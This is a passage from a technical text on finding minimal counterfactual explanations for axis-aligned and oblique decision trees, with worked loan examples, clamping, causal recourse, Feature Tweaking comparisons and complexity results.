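1. **Natural limits.** A salary can't be negative, and a week has only so many hours. Each limit is an interval, l ≤ xᵢ ≤ u.
2. **Fixed features.** Race and country of birth keep their source values, so xᵢ = sourceᵢ.
3. **One-way changes.** Age can rise but not fall, so xᵢ ≥ sourceᵢ.
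4. **The user's own refusals.** An applicant may not want to change their marital status, or may be unable to wait more than a few months.

Whoever runs the search can set the first three kinds of constraint once, but refusals differ from person to person. A new constraint only removes candidates, so it can never lower the minimum cost. Running the search again after each refusal shows the person how much that refusal adds to the minimum cost.

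If the loan applicant can pay off at most $12,000, their debt stays at 2.8 or more, which rules out the lower left rectangle. The minimum cost under ℓ1 then rises from 1.5 to 2, and the applicant must also earn $10,000 more. If they can't raise their income either, they can't reach either approved rectangle, and an exact search proves that no counterfactual exists.

Budde and colleagues measured how often a search still finds an answer as applicants refuse to change more features. They simulated loan applicants with four changeable features: income, savings, loan duration and loan amount. A grid search found an acceptable answer for 95.9% of applicants when all four could change, 79.6% with three, 53.9% with two and 22.0% with one. Part of the drop comes from a plausibility constraint, which required the answer to resemble real data, but the trend was similar without it. The average cost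 rose only from 0.057 to 0.077, but that average excludes applicants for whom the search no longer found an answer.

Some constraints link several features. Parmentier and Vidal list linear relations, logical rules and limits on a resource such as time. A logical rule could require, for instance, that a person's age rise by at least two years if they gain a degree.

### More than one acceptable class

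A target can also be a set of classes. A borrower might accept either a standard loan or one with a higher interest rate, and the search then covers every leaf with either label. If the borrower prefers one class to the other, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada suggest adding a cost L for the class itself and minimising

E(x; source) + L(T(x)).

Suppose applicants in the lower left rectangle of the loan tree can get only the more expensive loan. Under ℓ1, the cost of reaching that rectangle is 1.5, and the cost of reaching the lower right one is 2. If the higher rate adds more than 0.5 to the total, the lower right rectangle is better. The formula can also include the source's own class. Keeping that class has no cost of change, so if L(refuse) is below the total for every other option, the best answer is to change nothing. These comparisons make sense only if L and E use the same units.

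### The Adult income example

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada trained an oblique tree on the Adult data and searched for counterfactuals for one man, using squared ℓ2 distance as the cost. He was 25, Black, born in the United States and never married. He had left school after 11th grade and worked 40 hours a week as a machine operator for a private employer. The tree predicted an income below $50,000, and the target was the higher class. They ran the search three times, fixing more features each time.

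| Fixed features | Changes in the answer |
|---|---|
| None | Race to Asian-Pacific Islander; native country to Peru; capital loss from $0 to $1 |
| Race, native country, sex | Education to a vocational associate degree; marital status to "married, armed forces spouse"; hours from 40 to 39 |
| Also education, marital status, relationship | Employer to federal government; occupation to armed forces; capital gain from $0 to $1; capital loss from $0 to $3 |

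The man can't act on the first answer, but an auditor would want to see it because it shows that the prediction depends on race and national origin. Wachter and colleagues similarly found that the answers for Black law students always included a change of race to white. An auditor checking for discrimination should therefore let the search change race, while someone advising an applicant should hold it constant.

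The features seem to have been in raw units, since the average squared distance to stored records in the target class was as high as 19 million. In raw units, the three answers would cost 5, 5 and 14. The first two are tied, at least up to rounding, so the unconstrained search might as easily have returned the answer about education. If differences were divided by the range and the one-hot cost were halved, changing the man's country would cost as much as changing his work hours by 98, and quite different answers might have had the lowest cost.

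Some of the changes make little sense as advice. In the second answer, the man acquires a degree without getting any older, and he works an hour less yet moves into the higher income class. The shorter hours and the other changes together put him in a leaf with the right label, but this doesn't mean that working less raises pay. In the third answer, a capital loss of $3 helps raise his predicted income, perhaps because people who report capital losses tend to own investments and earn more, and the tree reflects that pattern.

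### Changing an input and changing the world

Karimi and colleagues argue that counterfactuals can be bad advice even when the model is sensible, because one change in a person's life often causes others. In their example, the applicant needs $25,000 more in salary or $5,000 more in the bank. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance. Salary plus five times the balance is then 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, and the lender approves. An ordinary counterfactual search holds the balance fixed, so it overstates the raise the applicant needs.

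A search that ignores how one feature affects another can also understate the change needed. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that requires income to exceed spending by 1 unit. An applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 seems to need 0.5 more income. But if spending rises by α for every extra unit of income, the applicant needs 0.5/(1 − α) more. That is twice as much when α = 0.5, and no raise is enough when α is 1 or more.

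Karimi and colleagues search for the lowest-cost intervention, taking into account how changing one feature affects others. They use a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each feature depends on others. For each person, the method first calculates the part of each feature that the equations leave unexplained. It then sets the features that the person acts on and recalculates the features that depend on them. Karimi and colleagues prove that acting only on the features that differ in a counterfactual is, in general, guaranteed to flip the prediction only if those features affect no others. They also prove that the lowest-cost intervention never costs more than actions that achieve the counterfactual directly.

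Karimi and colleagues compared the two approaches on German credit data, using 50 people whom the model had rated as risky. When the model was a decision tree, ordinary counterfactual advice had a 65% higher cost on average. One 32-year-old man could wait six years, or he could wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten his repayment period. The size of the difference in cost depends on the causal equations, which were estimated by linear regression, and on the scale used to measure changes. In the salary example, the $10,000 raise has about half the cost of the $5,000 deposit if each change is divided by its feature's range, but twice the cost in raw dollars.

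Exact search still works with a causal model if the equations are linear and each action adds to a feature without breaking its links to the others. If the vector a lists the actions, the resulting input is source + Ga for some matrix G. The inequalities that define each leaf region are then linear in a, so the same leaf-by-leaf search finds the lowest-cost action. In the salary example, the condition becomes 2.5a₁ + 5a₂ ≥ 25,000, where a₁ is the raise and a₂ the deposit. A causal model also changes what it means for a feature to be fixed. Karimi and colleagues distinguish race, which can't change at all, from a credit score, which nobody can set directly but which may improve when savings grow.

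Wachter and colleagues defended leaving causes out because accurate causal models are very hard to build and to explain to the public, and because counterfactuals can help people find errors in their data. If a bank has recorded the wrong debt, correcting the record doesn't change the applicant's salary, so it is reasonable to treat the features as independent. This defence works for audits and corrections but is much weaker for advice, since someone who acts on advice will experience the side effects whether or not anyone has modelled them. Without a credible causal model, it is more honest to present the result as a set of values for which the tree would predict approval than as a plan.

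Even a correct causal model may not guarantee approval. Plečko and colleagues compare reapplying to retaking an exam, where the student's sleep and stress may differ the second time. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) add in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* that a change can improve the prediction without improving the outcome the lender cares about. For example, opening dummy credit card accounts might raise an applicant's credit score but not their ability to repay. If many applicants do this, the model becomes less accurate, and the same advice may stop working once the lender retrains the model.

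## Solving an axis-aligned tree exactly

Once the measure of change and the constraints are defined, finding the smallest change for an axis-aligned tree takes only comparisons and simple arithmetic. The method finds the smallest change that reaches each leaf region with the target label, then returns the smallest of those changes.

### Why one leaf at a time is enough

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada state the result behind this method as a theorem. Let Rᵢ be the region of leaf i, and let C be the set of inputs that satisfy the extra constraints. Then

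min of E(x; source) over all x in C with T(x) = target class
= min, over the leaves i with the target label, of the min of E(x; source) over all x in both Rᵢ and C.

The minimum distance to a counterfactual equals the lowest of the minimum distances to the target leaves. It can't be higher, because the closest point in any target leaf is itself a counterfactual. It can't be lower, because the optimal counterfactual lies in some target leaf and is at least as far away as the closest point in that leaf. If no input in a leaf meets the constraints, the leaf's minimum counts as infinite. If this is true of every target leaf, no counterfactual exists.

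The proof uses only one property of the tree, that each input reaches exactly one leaf. The tests and the cost function can take any form. The theorem therefore also holds for oblique trees, but the problem inside each leaf is much easier when the leaf region is a box.

### Clamping

Inside a box, each feature d has an interval from lower_d to upper_d. The tests on the path set these limits, and any constraint on a single feature can tighten them. For example, a rule that age can't fall raises the lower limit for age to the source's age.

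Suppose the cost adds up over features, so that E(x; source) is a sum of terms E_d(x_d; source_d). Choosing a value for one feature of a box doesn't restrict the others, so each term can be as small as its own interval allows. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada assume that each term is convex, never negative, and zero at the source value. There are then three cases:

- If the source value is inside the interval, leaving it alone costs nothing.
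- If it is below the interval, the best value is the lower limit. Any other allowed value x_d is further away in the same direction, so the lower limit is a weighted average of source_d and x_d. By convexity, its cost is at most the same weighted average of 0 and E_d(x_d), which is no more than E_d(x_d).
- If it is above the interval, the best value is the upper limit, by the same argument.

This rule is known as clamping, and a single formula covers all three cases:

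x_d = median(source_d, lower_d, upper_d).

The argument needs only that a feature's cost never falls as its value moves away from the source, so convexity isn't required. Clamping therefore also works for ℓ0, which isn't convex, and for costs that penalize an increase more than a decrease. It also works for ℓ∞, which takes a maximum instead of a sum, because the clamped point minimizes the change in every feature at once.

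Clamping can fail when the cost includes pair terms. With the adviser's cost from the loan example, the clamped point (4, 2.5) doesn't have the lowest cost in its leaf region, because a lower income reduces the cost. A constraint that links two features, such as a cap on debt as a share of income, can also rule out the clamped point. In both cases the theorem still holds, but each leaf needs an optimiser instead of clamping.

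Clamping can start from a point other than the source. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada mention a borrower who is already approved for a mortgage and wants to know whether a smaller down payment would still be enough. The target class is then the borrower's current class, and the cost is lowest at the borrower's preferred values. Clamping those values into each approved box gives the answer.

### The loan tree

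For the applicant at (4, 4), clamping into the two approved rectangles gives these results:

| | Lower right rectangle | Lower left rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| Income | median(4, 5, ∞) = 5 | median(4, −∞, 5) = 4 |
| Debt | median(4, −∞, 3) = 3 | median(4, −∞, 2.5) = 2.5 |
| Change | (+1, −1) | (0, −1.5) |
| ℓ1 | 2 | **1.5** |
| Squared ℓ2 | **2** | 2.25 |

These are the two points from the earlier comparison of costs, with (4, 2.5) optimal under ℓ1 and (5, 3) under squared ℓ2.

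The difference is a counterexample to Corollary 3.4 of the 2021 paper, which concerns costs of the form λ₁·ℓ1 + λ₂·(squared ℓ2), where neither coefficient is negative. It states that on an axis-aligned tree the solution is the same for all values of λ₁ and λ₂. For the loan applicant, the two candidates cost

2λ₁ + 2λ₂ for (5, 3), and
1.5λ₁ + 2.25λ₂ for (4, 2.5).

The costs are equal when λ₂ = 2λ₁. If λ₂ is smaller than that, the applicant should only pay off debt, and if it is larger, they should also earn more.

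The corollary is correct within a single leaf, because the clamped point doesn't depend on the coefficients λ₁ and λ₂. The error is in the last step, which picks the best leaf by comparing objective values that vary with those coefficients. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada point out just after the corollary that giving each feature its own weight can change which leaf is best, and changing λ₁ and λ₂ can also change it.

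Changing the units can change the answer. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 and money in units of $10,000, the two candidates have objective values of 4 and 3.75, so the search chooses paying off debt. In units of $1,000, the same changes have values of 220 and 240, so it chooses the other leaf. This happens because multiplying all the changes by ten multiplies ℓ1 by ten but squared ℓ2 by a hundred.

The mistake doesn't affect the algorithm, which always compares leaves under the distance the user chose. It affects anyone who solves the problem under one distance and assumes the answer holds for the other. If the same leaf is closest under both ℓ1 and squared ℓ2, it is also closest under every mixture of the two. The two distances always agree on the closest leaf when each target leaf requires a change to only one feature, because both then rank the leaves by the size of that change.

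### A walk down the tree

The most direct program computes every leaf's box once per tree, then clamps the source into each target box. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) describes such a method for any ℓp norm, including ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. For a tree with n nodes and d features, computing the boxes and measuring the distances each take time proportional to n times d.

Most of that work is unnecessary, because a feature that no test on the path mentions keeps its source value and adds nothing to the cost. The program can instead carry a running cost down the tree and update it at each test. Here clamp(v, lo, hi) stands for the median of v, lo and hi:

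```
best_cost ← ∞,  best_leaf ← none
for each feature d:
    lo_d, hi_d ← limits from the constraints (−∞ and ∞ if none)
start ← total cost of clamping the source into these limits
visit(root, start)

function visit(node, cost):
    if cost ≥ best_cost: return
    if node is a leaf:
        if its label is the target class:
            best_cost ← cost,  best_leaf ← node
        return
    t ← feature tested at node,  η ← threshold at node
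    old ← E_t(clamp(source_t, lo_t, hi_t))
    for each branch, starting with the one the source would take:
        save lo_t and hi_t
        if the branch is "below η":  hi_t ← min(hi_t, η)
        if the branch is "η or more": lo_t ← max(lo_t, η)
        if lo_t ≤ hi_t:
            new ← E_t(clamp(source_t, lo_t, hi_t))
            visit(child on this branch, cost − old + new)
        restore lo_t and hi_t
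```

At the end, following the path to best_leaf once more gives its box, and clamping the source into that box gives the counterfactual.

The program subtracts the old term because a path can test the same feature more than once. If a path requires an income of at least 5 and later one of at least 7, an applicant with an income of 4 must raise it by 3 in total. The program adds 1 to the ℓ1 distance at the first test and replaces that 1 with 3 at the second. Without the subtraction, the total would be 4 instead of 3.

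The walk visits each node at most once and does a fixed amount of work there, so its running time is proportional to n. Without constraints, the running time doesn't depend on the number of features. One of the trees that Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada tested classifies 784-pixel images of handwritten digits but is only 19 levels deep, so an optimal counterfactual changes at most 19 pixels and the walk doesn't need to process the others.

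Chen and colleagues published this kind of walk in 2019 for robustness verification, which finds how far an input can move before its class changes. They define a feature's displacement as zero inside the leaf's interval and the distance to the nearer end outside it, which is the same change that clamping makes. Since they measure the total change by ℓ∞, their program keeps a running maximum instead of a running sum. It also accepts any leaf whose label differs from the original one, whereas a counterfactual search may accept only one class. The two problems otherwise have the same solution.

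A running time proportional to n is fast only if the tree is a reasonable size. In *Interpretable Predictions of Tree-based Ensembles via Actionable Feature Tweaking* (2017), Tolomei, Haines and colleagues describe the worst case of a similar search as exponential in the number of features, k, because a tree of depth k could have 2^k leaves. With their 45 features, that would be about 35 trillion leaves. But ordinary training creates a leaf only if at least one training record reaches it, and they trained on about 1,200 records, so none of their trees could have had more than about 1,200 leaves.

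### Cutting branches

The running cost never falls on the way down the tree, because each test can only shrink an interval, and the distance from a fixed value to a shrinking interval can't decrease. The cost at a node is therefore a lower bound on the cost of every leaf below it. If this bound is at least as high as the cost of the best leaf found so far, nothing below the node can improve on that leaf, so the first line of the function skips the whole branch.

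In the loan tree under ℓ1, the walk starts with the branch for incomes below 5, which requires no change to the applicant's features. It passes the leaf where the bank refuses the loan and reaches the approved leaf at a distance of 1.5. Crossing the root test requires a distance of only 1, so the walk must also search the other side, but it rejects the approved leaf there because its distance is 2. Under ℓ0, the first approved leaf is at a distance of 1. Crossing the root test also requires a distance of 1, so the walk skips the other half of the tree.

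Taking the source's own branch first tends to find a target leaf that needs only a small change early, which makes later cuts more likely. A program can also record which classes occur below each node and skip the branches that don't contain the target. This helps most when there are many classes, as in a tree that recognises the 26 letters of the alphabet. None of these shortcuts improves the worst case, in which the target leaf that needs the smallest change comes last and the walk has to visit every node.

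The search is still exact with these cuts. When it ends, every leaf has the wrong label, conflicts with the constraints, or requires a change at least as large as the answer. A record of which reason applies to each leaf or branch is an optimality certificate, a proof that no smaller allowed change flips the prediction. Someone else can check it without repeating the search.

### More than one answer

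The search can also return the closest point in every target leaf, ordered by distance. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada suggest this to give people a choice. Under ℓ1, the loan applicant would see the change to debt alone first, then the change to both features, and might prefer the second if they expect a raise. To list the k closest leaves, the program compares each branch with the k-th smallest distance found so far instead of the smallest.

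Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada seem too optimistic in arguing that the options will differ markedly because leaf regions usually lie far apart. Neighbouring leaves often have the same label, especially where an axis-aligned tree approximates a slanting boundary with a staircase, and their best points can be nearly identical. Some options are also pointless. If the lower left rectangle had a further test at a debt of 1, with approval on both sides, the list would include paying off $30,000 as an alternative to paying off $15,000. A sensible program would drop any option that includes all the changes of another and goes further.

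### Feature Tweaking on a single tree

Tolomei and colleagues developed Feature Tweaking at Yahoo to suggest improvements to low-quality advertisements. They designed it for forests but wrote that with only one tree "our problem can be solved optimally". The method lists every path to a leaf with the desired label and builds one candidate for each path. For each test x_i ≤ θ_i on the path, it sets the feature to θ_i − ε, and for each test x_i > θ_i, it sets the feature to θ_i + ε, where ε is a small number chosen by the user. It then returns the candidate that changes the input least, among those the model assigns to the desired class.

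This formula moves every feature on the path, even those that already pass their tests. For the loan applicant at (4, 4) with ε = 0.1, the candidate in the lower left rectangle is (4.9, 2.4). The debt has to fall, but the applicant's income of 4 was already below 5, so the $9,000 raise is unnecessary. The candidate in the lower right rectangle is (5.1, 2.9).

| Cost | Feature Tweaking, lower left | Feature Tweaking, lower right | Clamping with the same margin, lower left |
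|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 2.5 | 2.2 | **1.6** |
| Squared ℓ2 | 3.37 | **2.42** | 2.56 |

Under ℓ1, Feature Tweaking picks the wrong leaf, and the change it returns is over a third larger than the minimum. Under squared ℓ2, it happens to give the right answer, because both features must change to reach the lower right rectangle.

The formula also assumes that each path tests a feature only once. Tolomei and colleagues make this assumption for simplicity and note that it isn't true in general. Suppose a path leads to approval only for incomes between 4.300 and 4.301. With ε = 0.1, the formula sets the income to 4.4 for one test and 4.201 for the other, both outside that range. The method then has no valid candidate for that leaf, whereas clamping treats the range like any other interval.

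The claim of optimality is true in a narrow sense. Tolomei and colleagues define their problem as choosing among the candidates that the formula produces, and checking every path does find the candidate with the smallest change. But a counterfactual outside that set can sometimes require a smaller change.

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada tested the claim on trees they trained with CART, a standard algorithm for axis-aligned trees. They drew 20 test inputs from each class in each of six datasets and ran both their exact search and Tolomei and colleagues' own code on them. The averages below are for squared ℓ2 without constraints.

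| Dataset | Exact search | Feature Tweaking | Inputs that Feature Tweaking solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.04 | 1.48 | 100% |
| Breast cancer | 0.13 | 0.36 | 100% |
| Spam email | 0.000017 | 0.005 | 100% |
| Letters | 0.014 | 0.22 | 100% |
| German credit | 2.60 | 87.88 | 22% |
| Adult | 2.05 | 1.00 | 28% |

The exact search solved every input, in 130 milliseconds or less on average. On the four datasets where Feature Tweaking also solved every input, it made much larger feature changes on average, which is strong evidence that Feature Tweaking isn't exact.

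In the last two rows, the averages for Feature Tweaking cover only the inputs it solved. On the Adult data, its average cost is lower than the average exact minimum, although no valid answer to the same problem can beat the minimum. The reported numbers don't fit the explanation that it solved only the easy cases. It solved about 11 of the 40 inputs, at a cost of exactly 1 each. If 11 people really had minima of 1 or less, the exact minima would have a standard deviation of at least 0.6, but Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada report 0.31.

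A more likely explanation is that these answers didn't describe valid people. Switching category has a cost of 2 under one-hot encoding, and the exact results look as if 39 people switched one category and one person switched two. Feature Tweaking handles only continuous features, so Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada let it treat the 0/1 variables as continuous and rounded them afterwards. A cost of exactly 1 suggests that it changed only one of these variables, which would give a person two occupations, for example, or none.

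The flaw in the formula is easy to fix. *Learning Decision Trees and Forests with Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) uses a version of Feature Tweaking that computes an optimal action for reaching each leaf region instead of stepping past every threshold. Unlike the original, this version also supports extra constraints. On a single tree, it is the same as the leaf-by-leaf search.

### How hard the problem is in theory

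Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, consider a simpler version of this problem, where every feature is either 0 or 1 and the size of a change is the number of features flipped. They prove that deciding whether at most k flips can change a model's output is NP-complete for the neural networks they study but takes only polynomial time for decision trees.

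Their algorithm works from the leaves up. It gives each leaf the value 0 if its label differs from the source's class and infinity if it doesn't. For each internal node it then computes

m(node) = min( m(branch the source takes), 1 + m(other branch) ).

The value at the root is the smallest number of flips. If we treat the loan tree's tests as 0/1 features, each debt node and the root get the value 1, which matches the ℓ0 minimum of one changed feature.

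This method requires that no path test the same feature twice, because it would otherwise count one change as two. Under this restriction, it also works for decision diagrams, in which different branches can rejoin. A diagram can have far more paths than nodes, so searching every path separately could take too long, but the upward pass computes each node's value only once.

Huang, Izza and colleagues (2021) study contrastive explanations in *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers*, allowing features of any type, including real numbers. A contrastive explanation is a set of features that can change the prediction if they take suitable new values while the rest stay fixed, and that contains no smaller set with this property. In a tree, each path to a different class contributes at most one such set, made up of the features whose source values fail a test on the path. Listing these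 sets and removing any that contains another gives all the contrastive explanations in polynomial time.

This result identifies which features to change but not by how much, so it doesn't determine which counterfactual is closest. In the loan tree, the path to the lower left rectangle gives the set {debt}, and the path to the lower right one gives {income, debt}. The method removes the second set because it contains the first, but under squared ℓ2 the optimal counterfactual changes both income and debt. The smallest contrastive explanation does give the ℓ0 minimum, since Ignatiev and colleagues link it to the points that differ from the source in the fewest features.

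Explaining why the tree made its original decision is harder. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. For the loan applicant, a debt of $40,000 is a sufficient reason, since the bank refuses at that level whatever their income. Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that computing every contrastive explanation of a tree's prediction is tractable, but computing every sufficient reason is typically infeasible.

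Artelt and colleagues warn that almost all the results in their survey assume binary features, and that the complexity of the problem with continuous features is largely unexplored. For a single axis-aligned tree, however, clamping finds the exact minimum with continuous features if the cost is a sum over features and each constraint involves only one feature. The walk takes time proportional to the size of the tree, plus one pass over the features to read the constraints.

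## Solving an oblique tree exactly

Searching one target leaf at a time also works for oblique trees. But each leaf region is a polytope with slanted sides, so finding its closest point requires solving a small optimisation problem instead of clamping.

### Why clamping fails

Suppose a lender offers a subsidised loan to people of modest means. With income x₁ and debt x₂ again in units of $10,000, the lender approves applicants who satisfy

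x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 10,

and refuses everyone else. An oblique tree with two tests expresses this rule, with a single leaf for approval.

Clamping needs an interval for each feature that doesn't depend on the other features. In this leaf, the debt limit depends on income. It is 3 at an income of 4, but 2 at an income of 3 or 6. The smallest box around the leaf region allows any income and any debt up to 3. Clamping an applicant at (6, 4) to this box gives (6, 3), where x₁ + 2x₂ is 12 and the lender still refuses.

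Clamping to the box still gives a lower bound on the distance to the leaf region, because the box contains the whole region.

### One program per leaf

With squared ℓ2 as the cost, the closest point in a leaf region is the solution of a quadratic program:

minimise the sum over d of (x_d − source_d)²,
subject to z_j (w_j·x + b_j) ≥ 0 for every test j on the path.

Users can add their own constraints as long as they are linear. Weighting the features or adding pair terms through a positive semidefinite matrix changes only the objective.

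With ℓ1, the variables t_d that bound the changes to the D features give a linear program:

minimise t₁ + … + t_D,
subject to −t_d ≤ x_d − source_d ≤ t_d for every feature d,
and z_j (w_j·x + b_j) ≥ 0 for every test j on the path.

An equivalent version writes x_d as source_d + u_d − v_d, where u_d ≥ 0 is the increase and v_d ≥ 0 is the decrease. It minimises the sum of the increases and decreases over all features, which makes it easy to give one a larger weight than the other.

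This second version also shows why ℓ1 changes few features. If the linear program has a solution, it has one at a corner of the feasible set. With m tests on the path and no other constraints, at most m of the increases and decreases are nonzero at a corner. So some ℓ1 optimum changes at most m features, even if the input has thousands. Squared ℓ2 usually changes every feature that has a nonzero weight in a test the answer only just passes.

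For the applicant at (6, 4), minimizing ℓ1 distance keeps income at 6 and lowers debt to 2, a distance of 2. Minimizing squared ℓ2 distance gives (5.2, 2.4) instead, which lowers income by $8,000. Its squared distance is 3.2, compared with 4 for (6, 2). If income can't fall, (6, 2) is the best point under both distances. When a leaf is a box, clamping the applicant's features to its bounds always gives a point that minimizes both distances, but when a leaf is a polytope, the best point can depend on which distance is used.

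Both the leaf region and the cost are convex, so a solver can't get stuck at a local minimum within a leaf. Carbonnel, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Multivariate Decision Trees*, note that linear programming finds the optimal counterfactual for an oblique tree in polynomial time when the cost is linear. They stress that this requires every feature to be a real number. Categorical features need integer variables, which make the problem harder.

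Other kinds of test can produce regions that aren't convex. *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (2026) uses a tree whose inputs are the data (A, b) of an optimisation problem. Each test checks whether a fixed candidate solution y satisfies the whole system Ay ≥ b. A "yes" adds one linear inequality for each row of the system, but a "no" means that at least one row fails, and the points where that happens don't usually form a convex set. The search still goes leaf by leaf, but it uses an approximation inside each leaf.

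### A leaf worked by hand

A subsidised-loan applicant at (4, 4) has x₁ − x₂ = 0 and x₁ + 2x₂ = 12, so both tests fail.

One shortcut is to project the applicant onto the boundary of one test at a time, moving the shortest straight-line distance to reach it. If the test a·x ≥ c fails, the projection adds a · (c − a·x)/‖a‖² to x, where ‖a‖ is the length of the weight vector a.

| Method | Result | x₁ − x₂ (at least 1) | x₁ + 2x₂ (at most 10) | Distance |
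|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test only | (4.5, 3.5) | 1 | 11.5, fails | 0.707 |
| Second test only | (3.6, 3.2) | 0.4, fails | 10 | 0.894 |
| First, then second | (4.2, 2.9) | 1.3 | 10 | 1.118 |
| Second, then first | (3.9, 2.9) | 1 | 9.7 | 1.105 |
| Quadratic program | (4, 3) | 1 | 10 | **1** |

Projecting onto either test alone violates the other. Projecting onto both in turn gives a valid counterfactual, and a program that stops as soon as every test passes would return it. But this change is 10% to 12% larger than necessary, and the result depends on the order of the tests.

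The optimality conditions for a convex program, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, confirm that (4, 3) is the minimum. The point must satisfy every test. The change from the source must also be a sum of the directions that lead into the leaf region, each multiplied by a number that isn't negative, and only tests that hold with equality may contribute. The direction is (1, −1) for the first test and (−1, −2) for the second. Both tests hold with equality at (4, 3), and

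(0, −1) = ⅓ (1, −1) + ⅓ (−1, −2).

Both multipliers are positive, so the point is optimal. At (4.2, 2.9) only the second test holds with equality, and the change (0.2, −1.1) isn't a multiple of (−1, −2), so that point can't be. (The multipliers are also the unknowns of the dual problem, which is easier to solve when there are very many features.)

The equal multipliers suggest an even simpler proof, which can be checked without a solver. Subtracting the first inequality from the second gives 3x₂ ≤ 9, so every point in this leaf has a debt of at most 3. The applicant's debt is 4, so it must fall by at least 1. Every point in the leaf is therefore at least 1 away under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and (4, 3) is exactly 1 away under all three.

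### Empty leaves and redundant tests

In an axis-aligned tree, a leaf region is empty when some feature's lower limit exceeds its upper limit. There is no such quick check for a polytope, but a solver detects when one is empty and can return a proof. Suppose the applicant can't bring their debt below 3.5. The two tests together require a debt of at most 3, so no counterfactual exists.

User constraints are the usual cause of an empty leaf, because a trained leaf normally contains at least one training record. A leaf is also empty if its path requires x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1 at one test and x₁ − x₂ < 1 at a later one. However, solvers replace "<" with "≤", so points on the line x₁ − x₂ = 1 satisfy both tests, and the solver may return one that the tree sends to another leaf. Requiring z_j (w_j·x + b_j) ≥ ε‖w_j‖ at each test, for some small positive ε, excludes the line and keeps every answer at least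 a straight-line distance ε from the edges of its leaf region. Without the factor ‖w_j‖, multiplying a test's weights and constant by ten would leave its boundary in place but make the margin ten times narrower.

Carbonnel and colleagues use the same emptiness check to find a sufficient reason for a decision. They fix some features at their source values and check whether any leaf with another label still contains a point. If none does, the fixed features guarantee the decision. They start with all the features fixed and release each in turn if the rest still guarantee the decision. This takes polynomial time and yields a set from which no feature can be dropped. For the applicant at (4, 4), fixing the debt at 4 empties the approved leaf, so the debt alone is a sufficient reason for the refusal. Income alone isn't, since (4, 3) has the same income and is approved. The set found this way isn't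 always the smallest possible, which is hard to find even for axis-aligned trees.

Some inequalities are redundant because the others already guarantee them. In the approved leaf, for instance, a rule that debt must stay below 5 is redundant. To test an inequality, one can minimise its left-hand side subject to all the others. If the minimum is not negative, the inequality is redundant. For the tree's own tests, the result doesn't depend on the applicant, so a program can do this once and reuse the shorter lists. On a path of ten tests, this shortens the work only slightly, and solvers already remove the obvious cases.

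Fixing features helps more, because each fixed value becomes part of a test's constant, leaving fewer variables. If only one feature can change, every test becomes an upper or lower limit on that feature and clamping works again. Suppose the applicant at (4, 4) can change only their debt. Both tests then require a debt of at most 3, and the answer is (4, 3). If they can change only their income, the first test requires at least 5 and the second at most 2, which is impossible. Repeating this for each feature finds the smallest single-feature change, and the full search then only needs to consider changes smaller than that.

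### Skipping subtrees

Solving a program for every target leaf guarantees the optimum, but walking down the tree can often avoid some of that work, as it does with boxes. The lower bound at a node is now the distance from the input to the closest point that satisfies every test on the path to that node.

```
function visit(node, point, cost):
    if cost ≥ best_cost: return
    if node is a leaf:
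        if its label is the target class:
            best_cost ← cost,  best_point ← point
        return
    near, far ← the branch that point takes, the other branch
    visit(near, point, cost)
    if distance from source to the far side of this test < best_cost:
        add the far branch's inequality to the path's constraints
        new_point, new_cost ← solve, starting from point
        visit(far, new_point, new_cost)
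```

The walk starts at the root with the source itself, or with the closest point that meets the user's constraints. At each node, the current point already satisfies the inequality for one of the two branches, so it is still the closest point on that branch, and only the other branch needs a new solution. The satisfied inequality must still be added to the constraints while the walk is below that branch. If adding the other branch's inequality makes the problem infeasible, the distance to that branch is infinite and the walk turns back.

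The new problem differs from the old one by a single inequality, so the solver can start from the solution it already has. This warm start usually takes far fewer steps than solving from scratch. The whole walk requires solving at most one problem per internal node, plus one at the start. It can still take longer than the plain method if the tree has few target leaves and the bounds are weak.

The distance check before each solve is fast because it involves one test and no solver. If the source misses a test by r, the distance to the other side under ℓ2 is r/‖w‖. Under ℓ1 it is r divided by the largest absolute weight, and under ℓ∞ it is r divided by the sum of the absolute weights. For the applicant at (4, 4), the ℓ2 distances are 0.707 for the first test and 0.894 for the second. If the lender's tree were larger and the search had already found an approval at a distance of 0.8, the second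 test would rule this leaf out, but the first would not.

One can also encode the entire tree as a single mixed-integer program whose solution gives both the leaf and the point. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a forest formulation of this kind that can handle oblique tests. For a single tree, listing the leaves is simpler.

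### Training with Tree Alternating Optimization

The search is exact for any oblique tree, but how useful its answer is depends on how well the tree was trained, and for decades oblique trees were hard to train well. CART picks each test by how well it separates the classes at that node and never revisits the choice. For an oblique test, it adjusts one weight at a time and tends to get stuck at a poor solution. Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali observe in *Alternating Optimization of Decision Trees, with Application to Learning Sparse Oblique Trees* that, for this reason, an axis-aligned tree often outperforms an oblique tree of similar size.

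Tree Alternating Optimization (TAO) starts with a complete tree and repeatedly improves its tests and labels to reduce the number of training records the whole tree misclassifies. The starting tree can come from CART. According to *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (2021), a large enough tree with random weights often works well too.

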